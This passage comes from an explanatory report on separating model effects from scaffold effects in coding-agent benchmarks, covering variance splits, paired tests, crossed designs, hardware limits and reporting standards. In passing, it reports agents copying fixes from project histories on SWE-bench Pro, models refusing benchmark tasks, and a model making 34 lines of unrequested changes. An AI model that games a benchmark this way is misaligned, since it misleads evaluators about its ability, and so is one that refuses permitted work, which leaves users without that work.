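| Claude 3.5 Sonnet in two scaffolds | 71% | 49% | 0.43 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet in three scaffolds | 85–88% | 57–61% | 0.62–0.72 |
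| Claude Opus 4.5 in two scaffolds | 93% | 67% | 0.79 |
| Most similar pair of different models in OpenHands | 88% | 50–62% | 0.68–0.76 |

Mehtiyev and Assunção don't identify the pair in the last row, so its range covers every pair whose resolution rates are close enough to allow that much agreement. Whichever pair it is, two different models in OpenHands agreed about as much as Claude 4 Sonnet did with itself in different scaffolds. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet scored 51.5 points apart in SWE-agent, so they could have agreed on at most 48.5% of tasks. Low agreement among models that share a scaffold therefore partly reflects that some of them are much weaker than others.

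The rise from 0.43 to 0.79 across Claude's generations remains after the correction, so Mehtiyev and Assunção may be right that newer models solve a more stable set of tasks. But a fair test of whether the model determines which tasks an agent solves would compare models of equal strength.

Their broader conclusion still has some support. SWE-agent and OpenHands both ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet. Switching to Claude 4 Sonnet added 33.0 points in SWE-agent and 17.4 in OpenHands. Switching from SWE-agent to OpenHands added 19.4 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.8 for Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, changing the model made more difference than changing between these two scaffolds.

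### The case for the scaffold

Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue from control theory that recovering from errors is a property of the scaffold, and that a better model can't make up for missing feedback. Their reasoning is that a model receives only what the scaffold puts in its context, and nothing carries over between steps unless the scaffold includes it again. This holds when the scaffold hides test results from the model. But a model with a command line can run the tests, read the output and correct its own patch, and models differ greatly in how well they do that. Nemotron-3 550B even did better with the simpler interface.

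Their evidence from published scores is more direct. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in the benchmark's standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. That 9.5-point gap is about twice the 4.9-point range among six leading models in the standard scaffold. The figures come from a leaderboard run by Morph, which sells tools for coding agents, and they include only one model outside the standard scaffold. Some agents are also known to have copied fixes from the project histories in SWE-bench Pro. If a scaffold made those histories easier to search, copying could explain part of its gain.

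Other published gaps are larger. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved 68% of a small subset of SWE-bench Verified in SWE-agent and 34% in a general-purpose scaffold. That is a good reason not to use a general-purpose scaffold for coding, but the gap between two established coding scaffolds will probably be smaller.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues also ran an experiment of their own, with three models in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal scaffold neither compresses the history nor retries failed commands. The improved one does both, and the full one also checks the agent's work, detects loops and can return to an earlier state. Each score is the average of two runs:

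| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Each model ranks first in one of the scaffolds. Zhang, Xu and colleagues count six reversals in nine comparisons, each of two models across two scaffolds. But three of the six depend on a lead of half a point, or one result out of 200, and none of the leads is larger than five points. Every model gains 8.5 to 13.0 points from the minimal scaffold to the full one, which is a much clearer difference.

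To compare the two factors, they split the variance of the scores. Let $B_{ms}$ be the score of model $m$ in scaffold $s$, $\bar B_m$ the model's average over scaffolds, $\bar B_s$ the scaffold's average over models, and $\bar B$ the overall average. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(B_{ms}) = \operatorname{Var}(\bar B_m) + \operatorname{Var}(\bar B_s) + \operatorname{mean}\left[(B_{ms} - \bar B_m - \bar B_s + \bar B)^2\right],$$

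where the last term is the interaction. Applying the formula to three sets of scores on SWE-bench Verified gives three very different answers:

| Scores | Model | Scaffold | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mehtiyev and Assunção: Claude 3.5 and 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent and OpenHands | 76% | 16% | 7% |
| Fan and colleagues: Mistral and Nemotron-3 550B with and without tools | 29% | 25% | 46% |
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues: three models in three scaffolds | 3% | 88% | 9% |

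The answers differ mainly because the researchers compared different things. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet are a generation apart. Zhang, Xu and colleagues chose three models that were close together on a coding leaderboard, and built some scaffolds to be clearly worse and others to be clearly better. This design almost guaranteed a small model effect and a large scaffold effect. They do limit their claim to comparable models and say the ratio isn't universal. They also concede that using leaderboard scores to decide which models are comparable is circular, since scaffolds affect those scores.

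No fixed share of a score belongs to the model, because a share describes how much one particular group of models varies compared with one particular group of scaffolds. For a company choosing among current models and popular scaffolds, the most relevant share would come from those same options. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark with a broader selection, scores varied more with the model than with the scaffold. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) reports that scores there spanned 4.9 points across five scaffolds around one model and 16.8 points across twelve models in one scaffold. The comparison slightly favours the models, because twelve scores usually span a wider range than five.

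Most of those scores come from a single run. *What Does a Harness Buy?* argues that researchers should compare a change of scaffold with a rerun in which nothing changes. For example, the two agents using Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.9 points apart, and on about 35 of the 500 tasks one agent succeeded and the other failed. If each agent was equally likely to be the one that succeeded on those tasks, the typical difference would be about six tasks, or 1.2 points. The gap is therefore no evidence that Sonar's scaffold is better than OpenHands, though it doesn't prove that they are equal.

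*What Does a Harness Buy?* found no scaffold that was consistently best across seven models. Some scaffolds had a real effect on the pass rate of particular models, but whether they raised or lowered it depended on the model.

Studies also disagree on whether changing the scaffold changes how models rank. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) cites a study of 66 combinations of leading models and scaffolds in which model rankings reversed. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites a study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations in which the rank order stayed stable. These findings can both be right, because a scaffold effect of five points will reorder models two points apart but not models thirty points apart.

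### Whether stronger models depend less on scaffolds

The dispute would soon stop mattering if scaffold effects were disappearing as models improved. Starace tested whether they were by running five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks such as searching the web and reading files. Starace published the hypotheses and design before collecting the data. Like coding tasks, GAIA's tasks need many steps and tools.

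The simplest scaffold alternates between reasoning and action. Another has a planner, an actor and a reviewer, and the third writes a full plan before it starts. The table gives the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points:

| Model | Easier tasks | Harder tasks | Harder tasks, errors counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
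| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

For the Claude models, many attempts in the two more complex scaffolds failed because of a fault in a web tool. The middle columns exclude those attempts, and the last column counts them as failures. Excluding them is right if the fault struck at random, but it makes the complex scaffolds look better than they are if the fault struck more often on difficult questions. The 28-point gap for Claude Opus 4.7 is probably near the top of the plausible range.

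The cause of that gap is also unclear, because the scaffolds differed in tools as well as planning. The simplest one had a full web browser but no text editor, while the other two had a web search tool and an editor. GPT-5.5's gap of six points on the harder tasks may be mostly noise, since noise alone can produce a gap between the highest and lowest of three scores.

On the easier tasks, the gap shrinks from Haiku to Sonnet to Opus, as Starace predicted. On the harder tasks, it doesn't shrink steadily in either column. The results also don't show that stronger models depend more on their scaffolds, since GPT-5.5, another leading model, has small gaps throughout.

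The difference between easy and hard tasks suggests another explanation for Mehtiyev and Assunção's trend. Scaffold gaps may shrink because a model is close to the highest score a particular test allows. On SWE-bench Verified, where Claude Opus 4.5 resolves nearly 80% of tasks and many of the rest have faulty tests, its scores with two scaffolds differ by 0.9 points. The same model's gaps are larger on harder benchmarks, at 9.5 points on SWE-bench Pro and, according to Vats and Golev, 5.7 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 (52.1% against 57.8%). The pairs of scaffolds differ between benchmarks, so this is only suggestive, but a small gap on an easy benchmark may not hold for harder work.

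Fan and colleagues' results support the idea that larger models within one family depend less on their tools. Having the full set of tools instead of a command line raised Nemotron-3 30B's score by 15.0 points and the 120B version's by 1.6, but lowered the 550B version's by 3.6. However, Mistral scores slightly above the largest Nemotron with full tools and depends on them more than the smallest Nemotron does. How much a model needs a tool seems to depend on which tools it learned to use as well as on how capable it is.

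Very small models may need the most help from a scaffold. Wang and Huang built the scaffold Mingbird for models with one to nine billion parameters. It checks that the requested files exist and meet certain conditions before it lets the model finish. In a comparison of four scaffolds with four models, Mingbird's average score was 0.886, and the best of the other three reached 0.631. Wang and Huang used their own tasks, so the comparison may favour their design. In a better-controlled test, they removed five of the checks made at the end of a run and changed nothing else. The score fell by 0.152 on 18 new tasks (95% interval 0.064 to 0.246).

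### Scaffolds that hide the difference between models

Testing models in the same scaffold doesn't always show which is better, because a bad enough scaffold can make every model fail most tasks. Fan and colleagues tested four models on SWE-bench Verified. With a context window of 32,000 tokens and a scaffold that didn't manage the history, the models scored between 6.4% and 12.6%, and the largest Nemotron came last, three percentage points behind the smallest. With a window of 128,000 tokens and a scaffold that managed the history, they scored between 25.2% and 68.6%, and the larger Nemotron models beat the smaller ones.

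A scaffold that does too much has the same effect. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) studied a data-collection benchmark in which an agent fetches many pages of records, removes duplicates and totals, retries failed requests and submits a clean file. In the original scaffold, ordinary software did nearly all of this. Two leading models each averaged 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

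The researchers then varied how much work the scaffold did. On a task about removing duplicates, seven models submitted identical, correct files in the original scaffold. When the models had to do everything themselves, four still got perfect scores, GPT-4o scored 0.4, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B scored zero. In an intermediate scaffold, the models only had to choose whether to retry or skip a failed request. They never chose to skip in 120 runs, so this choice revealed no difference between them.

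However, giving the model all the work doesn't isolate its intelligence. Llama 3.3 70B collected about 83% of the records in the intermediate scaffold, but submitted an empty file when working alone. Its score of zero therefore reflects trouble copying out and submitting the data, and is little evidence of how it handles faults.

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues propose that if a benchmark is meant to measure certain decisions, the scaffold must leave those decisions to the model. In coding, if the scaffold automatically finds the relevant file, the score can't measure how well the model searches a codebase, though it can still measure how well the complete agent works.

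### Similar scores at different costs

The choice of scaffold can matter even when it barely changes the score. Vats and Golev ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three scaffolds on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. Their pass rates for the same model differ by at most eight points, but the number of tokens used for each solved task varies about 40-fold:

| Scaffold and model | Pass rate | Tasks this implies | Tasks listed as solved | Tokens per solved task |
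|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose, Qwen | 48% | 24 | 23 | 28,142 |
| Goose, MiniMax | 38% | 19 | 17 | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK, Qwen | 50% | 25 | 25 | 841,201 |
| OpenHands-SDK, MiniMax | 46% | 23 | 21 | 843,286 |
| OpenCode, Qwen | 50% | 25 | 25 | 1,147,740 |
| OpenCode, MiniMax | 46% | 23 | 22 | 1,546,977 |

The paper reports pass rates and counts of solved tasks in different tables, and the two disagree in four of the six rows. The largest gap between scaffolds is eight points by the pass rates and ten by the counts. With only 50 tasks, neither gap is measured precisely enough to establish which scaffold solves more.

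Correcting the counts would hardly change the 40-fold ratio, but Goose's token total is a bigger reason to doubt it. With Qwen, Goose used about 13,500 tokens and 18 turns per attempt, or about 750 tokens per turn, compared with about 26,000 per turn for OpenCode. Since a model normally processes the run's history again at every turn, 750 tokens (a few paragraphs) looks too low. Vats and Golev took Goose's total from a single field in its output, while for the other two scaffolds they added up prompts, responses and cached text. Goose's field may leave out most of the text that its model processes repeatedly.

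They mention token accounting as one possible cause of the 40-fold gap but still consider the ratio robust. A safer comparison is between OpenHands-SDK and OpenCode, whose tokens they counted in the same way. Those two had equal pass rates, but OpenCode used 1.4 times as many tokens per solved task with Qwen and 1.8 times as many with MiniMax. This gap is much smaller, but it would still make a meaningful difference to the cost of running the agent.

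The scaffolds also failed in different ways, whichever model they used. OpenHands-SDK accepted a plausible but wrong solution six times with Qwen and eight times with MiniMax, while the other scaffolds never did. OpenCode more often ran out of time. For a user, a wrong answer that looks finished can be worse than no answer, but both count as zero in the pass rate.

### What to rank

There are three main proposals for what a leaderboard should compare. Each answers a different question, and the results for Mistral and Nemotron-3 550B show how much the choice can matter:

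| What to rank | Question it answers | Result for the two models |
|---|---|---|
| Models in one fixed scaffold | Which model works best under these conditions? | Mistral by 2.8 points with full tools; Nemotron by 24.0 with a command line |
| Each model in its best scaffold | Which model achieves more when someone adapts the scaffold to it? | Nemotron by 0.8 points |
| Model-scaffold pairs | Which complete agent should someone use? | Nemotron with a command line: 69.4% at $1.11 per task; Mistral with full tools: 68.6% at $3.14 |

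Using the same scaffold for every model removes an important confound, and Epoch AI has recommended mini-SWE-agent for this purpose. But a fixed scaffold can still favor some models over others. Mini-SWE-agent gives the model little more than a command line, which would probably suit Nemotron better than Mistral. A low score with mini-SWE-agent may mean that a model is weak, or only that it works badly with that interface.

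Ranking each model in its best scaffold makes sense when the aim is to find the most a model can do, for example to decide whether it needs safety precautions. But nobody knows which scaffold is best, and developers put unequal effort into finding it. Starace notes that METR spent two to three weeks of engineering work on tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon study, and less on the others. METR describes its results as reasonable lower bounds.

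Trying several scaffolds and reporting the best score also inflates the result by chance. Suppose five scaffolds are equally good for a model and each score has random error with a standard deviation of two points. The best of the five scores will be about 2.3 points too high on average. A company that tries five scaffolds will therefore score about 2.3 points higher on average than a rival that tries only one, even if their models are identical. Running the winning scaffold again and reporting only the new score would remove this advantage.

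Vats, Golev and Lewis all favour ranking the complete agent, because that is what people use. For a buyer this is the most useful ranking, especially if it includes cost and time. But it can't show whether a new product leads because of its model, which matters to researchers and to anyone who plans to use the same model in a different scaffold. Companies may also build their scaffolds around their own models. *Harness or Model?* (2026), a study on a private set of coding tasks, therefore tests whether some companies' models gain more than others' from their native scaffold.

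Zhang, Xu and colleagues want each leaderboard submission to include a "harness card", a structured description of the scaffold. It would cover seven areas: the environment and budgets, the tools, the handling of context, the rules for looping and retrying, the records kept, the checks on the work, and the permissions. They argue that without this information, scores on long tasks aren't a valid way to compare models.

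The case for disclosure is strong because it takes little effort and lets readers spot unfair comparisons, such as one between a model with a 50-step limit and a model with no limit. But a card can't show how many points a difference is worth, which requires running the models in the same scaffolds. Zhang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure may not stop developers from choosing whichever scaffold gives their model the highest score.

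Some of the credit for a score can't be divided between the model and the scaffold, even with full disclosure. Guo and colleagues describe a trend towards training models in the kind of environment where they will later work, which can teach a model habits that suit particular tools. When Nemotron-3 30B had only a command line on Terminal-Bench, 66% of its runs ended after it tried to call tools it didn't have. Fan and colleagues attribute this to patterns it had learned in training. Adding the missing tools would prevent those failures, and training the model to use a command line might too, so it makes little sense to blame only the model or only the scaffold.

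## How to design a comparison that isolates one cause

Mistral's 14-task lead over Nemotron with full tools could be luck, as could many of the gaps at the top of leaderboards. Before asking what caused a difference between two scores, a researcher needs to know how large a difference chance alone would produce.

### How much of a score is chance

For an agent that resolves a share $p$ of $N$ tasks, with one attempt at each, the standard error of the score is

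$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

It is the typical distance between the measured score and the score the agent would get on an unlimited supply of similar tasks. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way:

| Tasks | Score | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (as in SWE-bench Verified) | 80% | 1.8 points | ±3.5 points |
| 113 (as in DeepSWE) | 70% | 4.3 | ±8.4 |
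| 66 (as in Terminal-Bench 4.0) | 60% | 6.0 | ±11.8 |

This combines two kinds of luck: which tasks the benchmark happens to contain, and how the agent's runs happen to go. If the agent attempts each task $k$ times, the standard error becomes

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{tasks}} + V_{\text{runs}}/k}{N}},$$

where $V_{\text{tasks}}$ is the variance of the agent's success probability from task to task, and $V_{\text{runs}}$ is the average variance between runs on the same task. Extra runs shrink only $V_{\text{runs}}/k$.

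Suppose an agent always resolves 350 of 500 tasks, never resolves 50, and has an even chance of resolving each of the other 100. Its expected score is 80%, with $V_{\text{tasks}} = 0.11$ and $V_{\text{runs}} = 0.05$. Running each task five times instead of once reduces the standard error from 1.8 points to 1.5, and even a thousand runs per task would leave it at about 1.5. But if a developer only wants to know how the agent does on these 500 tasks, the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty, and five runs reduce the standard error from 1.0 points to 0.4.

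Real agents can vary more than this one. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) analyzes 60,000 trajectories on SWE-bench Verified from three models and two scaffolds. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, a setting meant to make the model always choose its most likely next word. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of an unchanged agent would differ by at least two points about a third of the time.

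### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

If a benchmark happens to contain many easy tasks, every agent benefits, so comparing two agents task by task removes much of the luck in the choice of tasks. Let $b$ be the number of tasks that only agent A resolves and $c$ the number that only agent B resolves. Tasks that both resolve or both fail don't affect the gap. McNemar's test uses

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}.$$

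Suppose A leads B by two points on 500 tasks, which means ten more tasks resolved. That lead could come from very different results:

| Only A resolves | Only B resolves | $\chi^2$ | Approximate p-value | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 100/50 = 2.0 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 12 | 2 | 100/14 ≈ 7.1 | 0.008 | 0.013 |

The p-value is the chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, if each agent were equally likely to win each of these tasks. The exact version treats each task as a coin flip and counts the possible splits directly, which is safer when there are few tasks. By either calculation, 12 wins to 2 is strong evidence that A is better, while 30 to 20 is weak evidence. If someone ran the agent in the earlier example twice, the two runs would differ on about 50 tasks, and about one time in five those tasks would split 30 to 20 or more unevenly.

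With several runs per task, a researcher can subtract one agent's success rate from the other's on each task and average the differences. Vats and Golev used a bootstrap to compute intervals for such averages. They drew 50 tasks at random from their 50, allowing repeats, and recalculated the average difference each time, for 10,000 draws. With the Qwen model, the scaffold Goose scored two points below OpenCode, with an interval from 12 points below to 8 above. Pairing the results by task gave this difference a margin of 10 points, compared with about 20 if the scaffolds had run on separate sets of tasks, since each scaffold's own score had a margin of 14.

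Small leads still take a lot of tasks to detect. To have an 80% chance of finding a real lead of $\delta$ at the usual 5% level, a researcher needs roughly

$$N \approx \frac{7.8\,D}{\delta^2}$$

tasks, where $D$ is the share on which the two agents get different results. If they differ on 10% of tasks, finding a two-point lead takes about 2,000 tasks, four times as many as SWE-bench Verified has. With 66 tasks, the lead would have to be about 11 points.

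A small p-value makes luck an unlikely explanation for one agent's lead over another, but the lead could still come from the model, the scaffold or something else that differed between the runs.

### Four designs

Researchers can narrow down the cause by controlling what varies:

| Design | What it holds fixed | What could still explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
| One agent across tasks | Model and scaffold | Task difficulty |
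| One task across agents | Task | Any difference between the agents |
| Every model in every scaffold | Tasks, and either the model or the scaffold in each comparison | Features bundled together in a scaffold; settings that suit one agent |
| Repeated runs of one agent on one task | Model, scaffold and task | Whatever happened earlier in the run |

Mehtiyev and Assunção used both simpler designs. They compared one agent's runs across tasks, then compared different agents on the same task, and got opposite answers about run length. Comparing agents on the same task works best if every agent attempts every task. Three of their 19 agents had missing runs because of timeouts or infrastructure failures, and one of the three had only 443 of the 500 runs. If the missing runs were mostly on hard tasks, an average over the remaining runs would make those agents look better than they are.

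Zhang, Xu and colleagues require a crossed experiment to test at least two models, each in at least two scaffolds, with the same task order, execution environment, grading script, model settings and stopping rules. In their own experiment, every run had a limit of 50 steps and 120 seconds per step. But their full scaffold added five features at once to their improved scaffold, so the experiment can show that the five helped together, but not which of them mattered. Finding that out requires switching one feature on or off at a time, as Fan and colleagues did with planning.

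Public leaderboards often fill only part of the grid. On the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.1, two models appear both in their own company's scaffold and in the benchmark's scaffold, Terminus 2:

| Model | Company's scaffold | Terminus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% (Codex) | 78.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1% (Claude Code) | 80.4% |

GPT-5.5 is 0.3 points ahead when each model uses its own company's scaffold, and Claude is 2.2 points ahead when both use the same scaffold. Without results for GPT-5.5 in Claude Code and Claude in Codex, we can't tell whether Codex is the better scaffold or just suits GPT-5.5 especially well.

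Running one agent on the same task several times gives the closest comparison between runs that differ in some way, such as length. Mehta's study used five runs per task, all with the same tools, instructions and temperature, and each starting from a fresh copy of the codebase. But the results rarely varied within a task, which left few useful comparisons.

### A regression for the crossed experiment

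A regression puts these comparisons into one equation. Let $r_{jmsk}$ be 1 if model $m$ in scaffold $s$ resolves task $j$ on run $k$, and 0 otherwise:

$$r_{jmsk} = \mu + \tau_j + \alpha_m + \gamma_s + \delta_{ms} + \varepsilon_{jmsk}.$$

One agent serves as the reference, with its $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\delta$ set to zero. If the reference is Mistral with full tools, the scores that Fan and colleagues measured give these coefficients:

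- $\mu$ is the reference agent's average score, 68.6%.
- $\tau_j$ is how much easier or harder task $j$ is than the average task.
- $\alpha_m$ is the effect of changing the model in the reference scaffold. For Nemotron it is −2.8 points.
- $\gamma_s$ is the effect of changing the scaffold for the reference model. For the plain command line it is −23.2 points.
- $\delta_{ms}$ is the interaction, meaning how much better or worse a model and scaffold do together than their separate effects predict. For Nemotron with a command line it is +26.8 points.
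- $\varepsilon_{jmsk}$ is everything else, including luck in the run.

These coefficients add up to Nemotron's score with a command line: 68.6 − 2.8 − 23.2 + 26.8 = 69.4%. The −2.8 is the effect of changing the model only under the reference scaffold. If the command line were the reference scaffold, the same change would have a coefficient of +24.0.

When every agent attempts every task equally often, the task terms leave the other coefficients unchanged but make them more precise, much as pairing does. When agents attempt different tasks, the task terms also adjust for difficulty, as long as the sets overlap. Four agents with five runs on each of 500 tasks produce 10,000 results, but these still cover only 500 tasks, so a calculation that treats all the results as independent will usually give intervals that are too narrow.

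Many researchers would use the logistic version, which replaces the left-hand side with the log-odds of success. It keeps predictions between 0% and 100%, and it splits the Rasch model's single ability for each agent into separate terms for the model, the scaffold and their interaction. The choice of version affects what counts as an interaction. If a scaffold raises one model from 50% to 60% and another from 90% to 93%, the gains differ by seven percentage points but are almost equal in log-odds.

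A researcher could also add run length to the equation, but its coefficient might not show how running longer affects the outcome, even in repeated runs of one agent on one task. An agent that misreads the bug early may search longer and then fail, in which case the misreading causes both the long run and the failure. A failing test can also make the agent keep working, in which case the difficulty lengthens the run.

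To find the effect of a behaviour, a researcher has to assign it at random. For example, whenever a run reaches step 30, the scaffold could randomly either make the agent submit its patch or let it continue. The researcher would then compare all the runs that had to submit with all those allowed to continue, however long those went on. That would measure the effect of permission to continue past step 30, but not the effect of each additional step, because agents would still choose how many to take.

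### Hardware, budgets and other settings

Programs that agents run can fail for lack of memory. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested the same Claude model in the same scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six hardware allowances. These ranged from no cap to a strict limit, under which the system stopped a task's environment as soon as it exceeded the recommended resources, even briefly.

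| Hardware allowance | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with the strictest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | No clear difference (p = 0.40) |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Raising resources to three times the recommended amount mostly prevented crashes in runs that would have failed anyway. Raising them further cut errors by another 1.6 points but increased the score by almost 4, so more than half of that increase must have come from something other than fewer crashes. Anthropic's explanation is that agents could now use approaches that need a lot of memory. In one task, some models began by installing a large set of data-science packages, which used up all the memory under a tight limit. Other models wrote the mathematics themselves and needed much less. The same hardware limit can therefore favour one model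 over another.

Anthropic recommends guaranteeing each task a certain amount of resources and setting a separate, higher limit at which the system stops the task. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, it suggests a limit of three times the recommended amount. That seems sensible, but scores in this range still differed by almost two points, and although the difference wasn't clear, that doesn't rule out an effect. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points in a test of 227 tasks, each run ten times.

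Anthropic also advises scepticism about leads of less than three points unless the set-ups match. That threshold is too low for a small benchmark. Anthropic puts ordinary sampling intervals at one to two points, but for a score of 60% on Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks, with one attempt per task, the standard error is 5.2 points. With five attempts per task, the standard error would still be 2.3 points even if every attempt counted as independent.

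Time, token and step budgets raise a similar problem. According to Snorkel AI, which supported work on Terminal-Bench, agents failed some tasks in version 3.0 because the budget was too small. The same budget can also constrain some agents more than others. According to Terminal-Bench's account of version 4.0, Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes hit its output limit and used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, while Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. Scores at several budgets would show whether a model can't do the work or only needs a larger budget.

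Vats and Golev deliberately left OpenCode without a turn limit, treating that as part of the product, while the other two scaffolds stopped at 40 turns. Among runs with recorded turn counts, OpenCode took 40 turns or more in 6 of 48 with Qwen and 14 of 48 with MiniMax. The unequal limits make it harder to tell which scaffold's way of working is better.

Raising a model's reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much it thinks before it acts, doesn't always improve results. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* describes a benchmark that penalises unrequested changes. At low effort, Claude Opus 5 fixed one problem by changing a single character. At a much higher setting, it also reorganised 34 lines of surrounding code.

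A model's name doesn't always identify which model produced a score. Two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, share that name. Mehta guarded against this by specifying exact model identifiers and completing all runs within a single period. Sometimes a score combines two models' answers. For a health benchmark in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI used Claude Opus 5 as a fallback when Claude Fable 5.1 refused to answer.

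Benchmarks change too. When the maintainers of Terminal-Bench repaired faulty tasks for version 2.1, the score of Claude Code with Opus 4.6 improved by 12.1%, as Terminal-Bench (2026) reports. Later scores for two other models moved by very different amounts:

| Model | Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.4% | 37.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 33.8% | 44.5% |

The version 3.0 scores come from Terminal-Bench, and the version 4.0 scores come from OpenAI. Between versions, the maintainers changed the time and hardware limits, removed eight tasks and repaired 19. They removed two of the eight because models refused them, which helps the models that refused more often. The two sets of scores may also differ in scaffold and reasoning effort, so nobody can attribute Claude's larger gain to any one change.

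Terminal-Bench now numbers its versions to show which scores are still comparable. If the first number changes, agents have to run the tasks again. If the second changes, existing runs have to be graded again. If the third changes, old scores remain valid.

Two more choices are how many attempts each task gets and how to treat attempts that crash. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that OpenAI ran its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems. As with the web-tool faults in Starace's study, excluding crashes is fair only if they occur at random. If an agent runs out of memory because it installs unnecessary packages, excluding the crash hides the agent's fault. Vats and Golev counted every infrastructure failure as unsolved, which avoids hiding such faults but can penalise an agent for failures it didn't cause. The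 safest course is to choose a rule before seeing the results and report the score both with crashes excluded and with crashes counted as unsolved.

### A two-point lead on Terminal-Bench 4.0

OpenAI's September 2026 launch table for GPT-6 Astra lists Astra at 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 55.8%. Neither score is possible with one attempt at each of the 66 tasks, since 38 successes would give 57.6% and 37 would give 56.1%. The scores match 191 and 184 successes in 330 attempts, or five attempts per task. If each model made five attempts per task, Astra had seven more successes than Fable in 330 attempts.

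If runs vary as much as in the made-up agent at the start ($V_{\text{runs}} = 0.05$), luck in the runs alone gives the gap a standard error of about 1.7 points. A lead of 2.1 points is then weak evidence that Astra is better even on these 66 tasks, and weaker evidence that it is better at command-line work in general. To judge the lead properly, a reader would need to know:

- **Results for each task.** A paired test depends on whether Astra was slightly ahead on a few tasks or the two models won very different ones.
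- **Who ran Claude, and in which scaffold.** On Terminal-Bench 2.1, R&D World's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 model scores* (2026) lists Claude Mythos 5 at 84.3% in OpenAI's figures and 88.0% in Anthropic's, which used mini-SWE-agent. GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over it is 4.5 points with the lower figure and 0.8 with the higher.
- **The reasoning effort.** OpenAI notes that its scores are "the maximum at any effort". Picking the best of several settings inflates a score, just as picking the best of several scaffolds does.
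- **The limits that applied.** Version 4.0 gives every task eight hours and sets hardware limits by Anthropic's method, but a company running the benchmark on its own machines might use others.
- **How errors and refusals counted.** The benchmark's maintainers say that most remaining errors are refusals and runs that exceed the output limit. Claude Opus 5's 52.6% in the same table matches no whole number of successes out of 330. It does match 173 out of 329, so one attempt may be missing.
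- **Whether any agent found a published solution.** The maintainers removed two tasks because solutions to them were public.

Running models in the same scaffold settles one of these questions. On the older Terminal-Bench 2.1, Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first with 87.64% and GPT-6 Astra second with 87.27%, both using the Terminus 2 scaffold. Those scores match 234 and 233 successes in 267 attempts (three per task), so first place may depend on a single attempt.

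Newer models have since passed Astra's score on version 4.0. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first with 67.2%, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%. Gemini ran at the "High" effort setting and Astra at "Max", but the two companies' settings may not allow the same amount of thinking. If each task again had three attempts, first and third place differ by six successful attempts out of 198.

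### What to report, and what it costs

Several groups have proposed reporting standards. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu, Jin and colleagues published in 2025, is for people who build benchmarks. It covers whether a task requires the intended capability, whether the grading recognises real success, and whether the designers disclose known weaknesses. For people who publish scores, the other proposals suggest a short list:

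- The benchmark's version, any tasks left out, and the audit trail that Ganhotra proposes.
- The exact model identifier, the dates of the runs, and the reasoning effort.
- A description of the scaffold, such as the harness card from Zhang, Xu and colleagues.
- Time, token and step limits, together with the guaranteed hardware and the hard limit that Anthropic wants evaluators to state separately.
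- The number of attempts per task, and an interval that specifies whether it covers variation between runs, between tasks, or both.
- Each task's result, including crashes and refusals, so that others can run a paired test or apply a different rule for exclusions.
- Tokens and time alongside the pass rate, as Vats and Golev recommend.

Most of this costs little, because the evaluator already has the information. Repeated runs are the main expense. Ge and colleagues put the cost of running one agent on SWE-bench Verified at $350 to $500, so testing two models in two scaffolds, with five runs of each combination, would cost $7,000 to $10,000. A laboratory can easily afford that, but many academic groups can't. They could save money by running fewer tasks, but they would then detect only larger differences.

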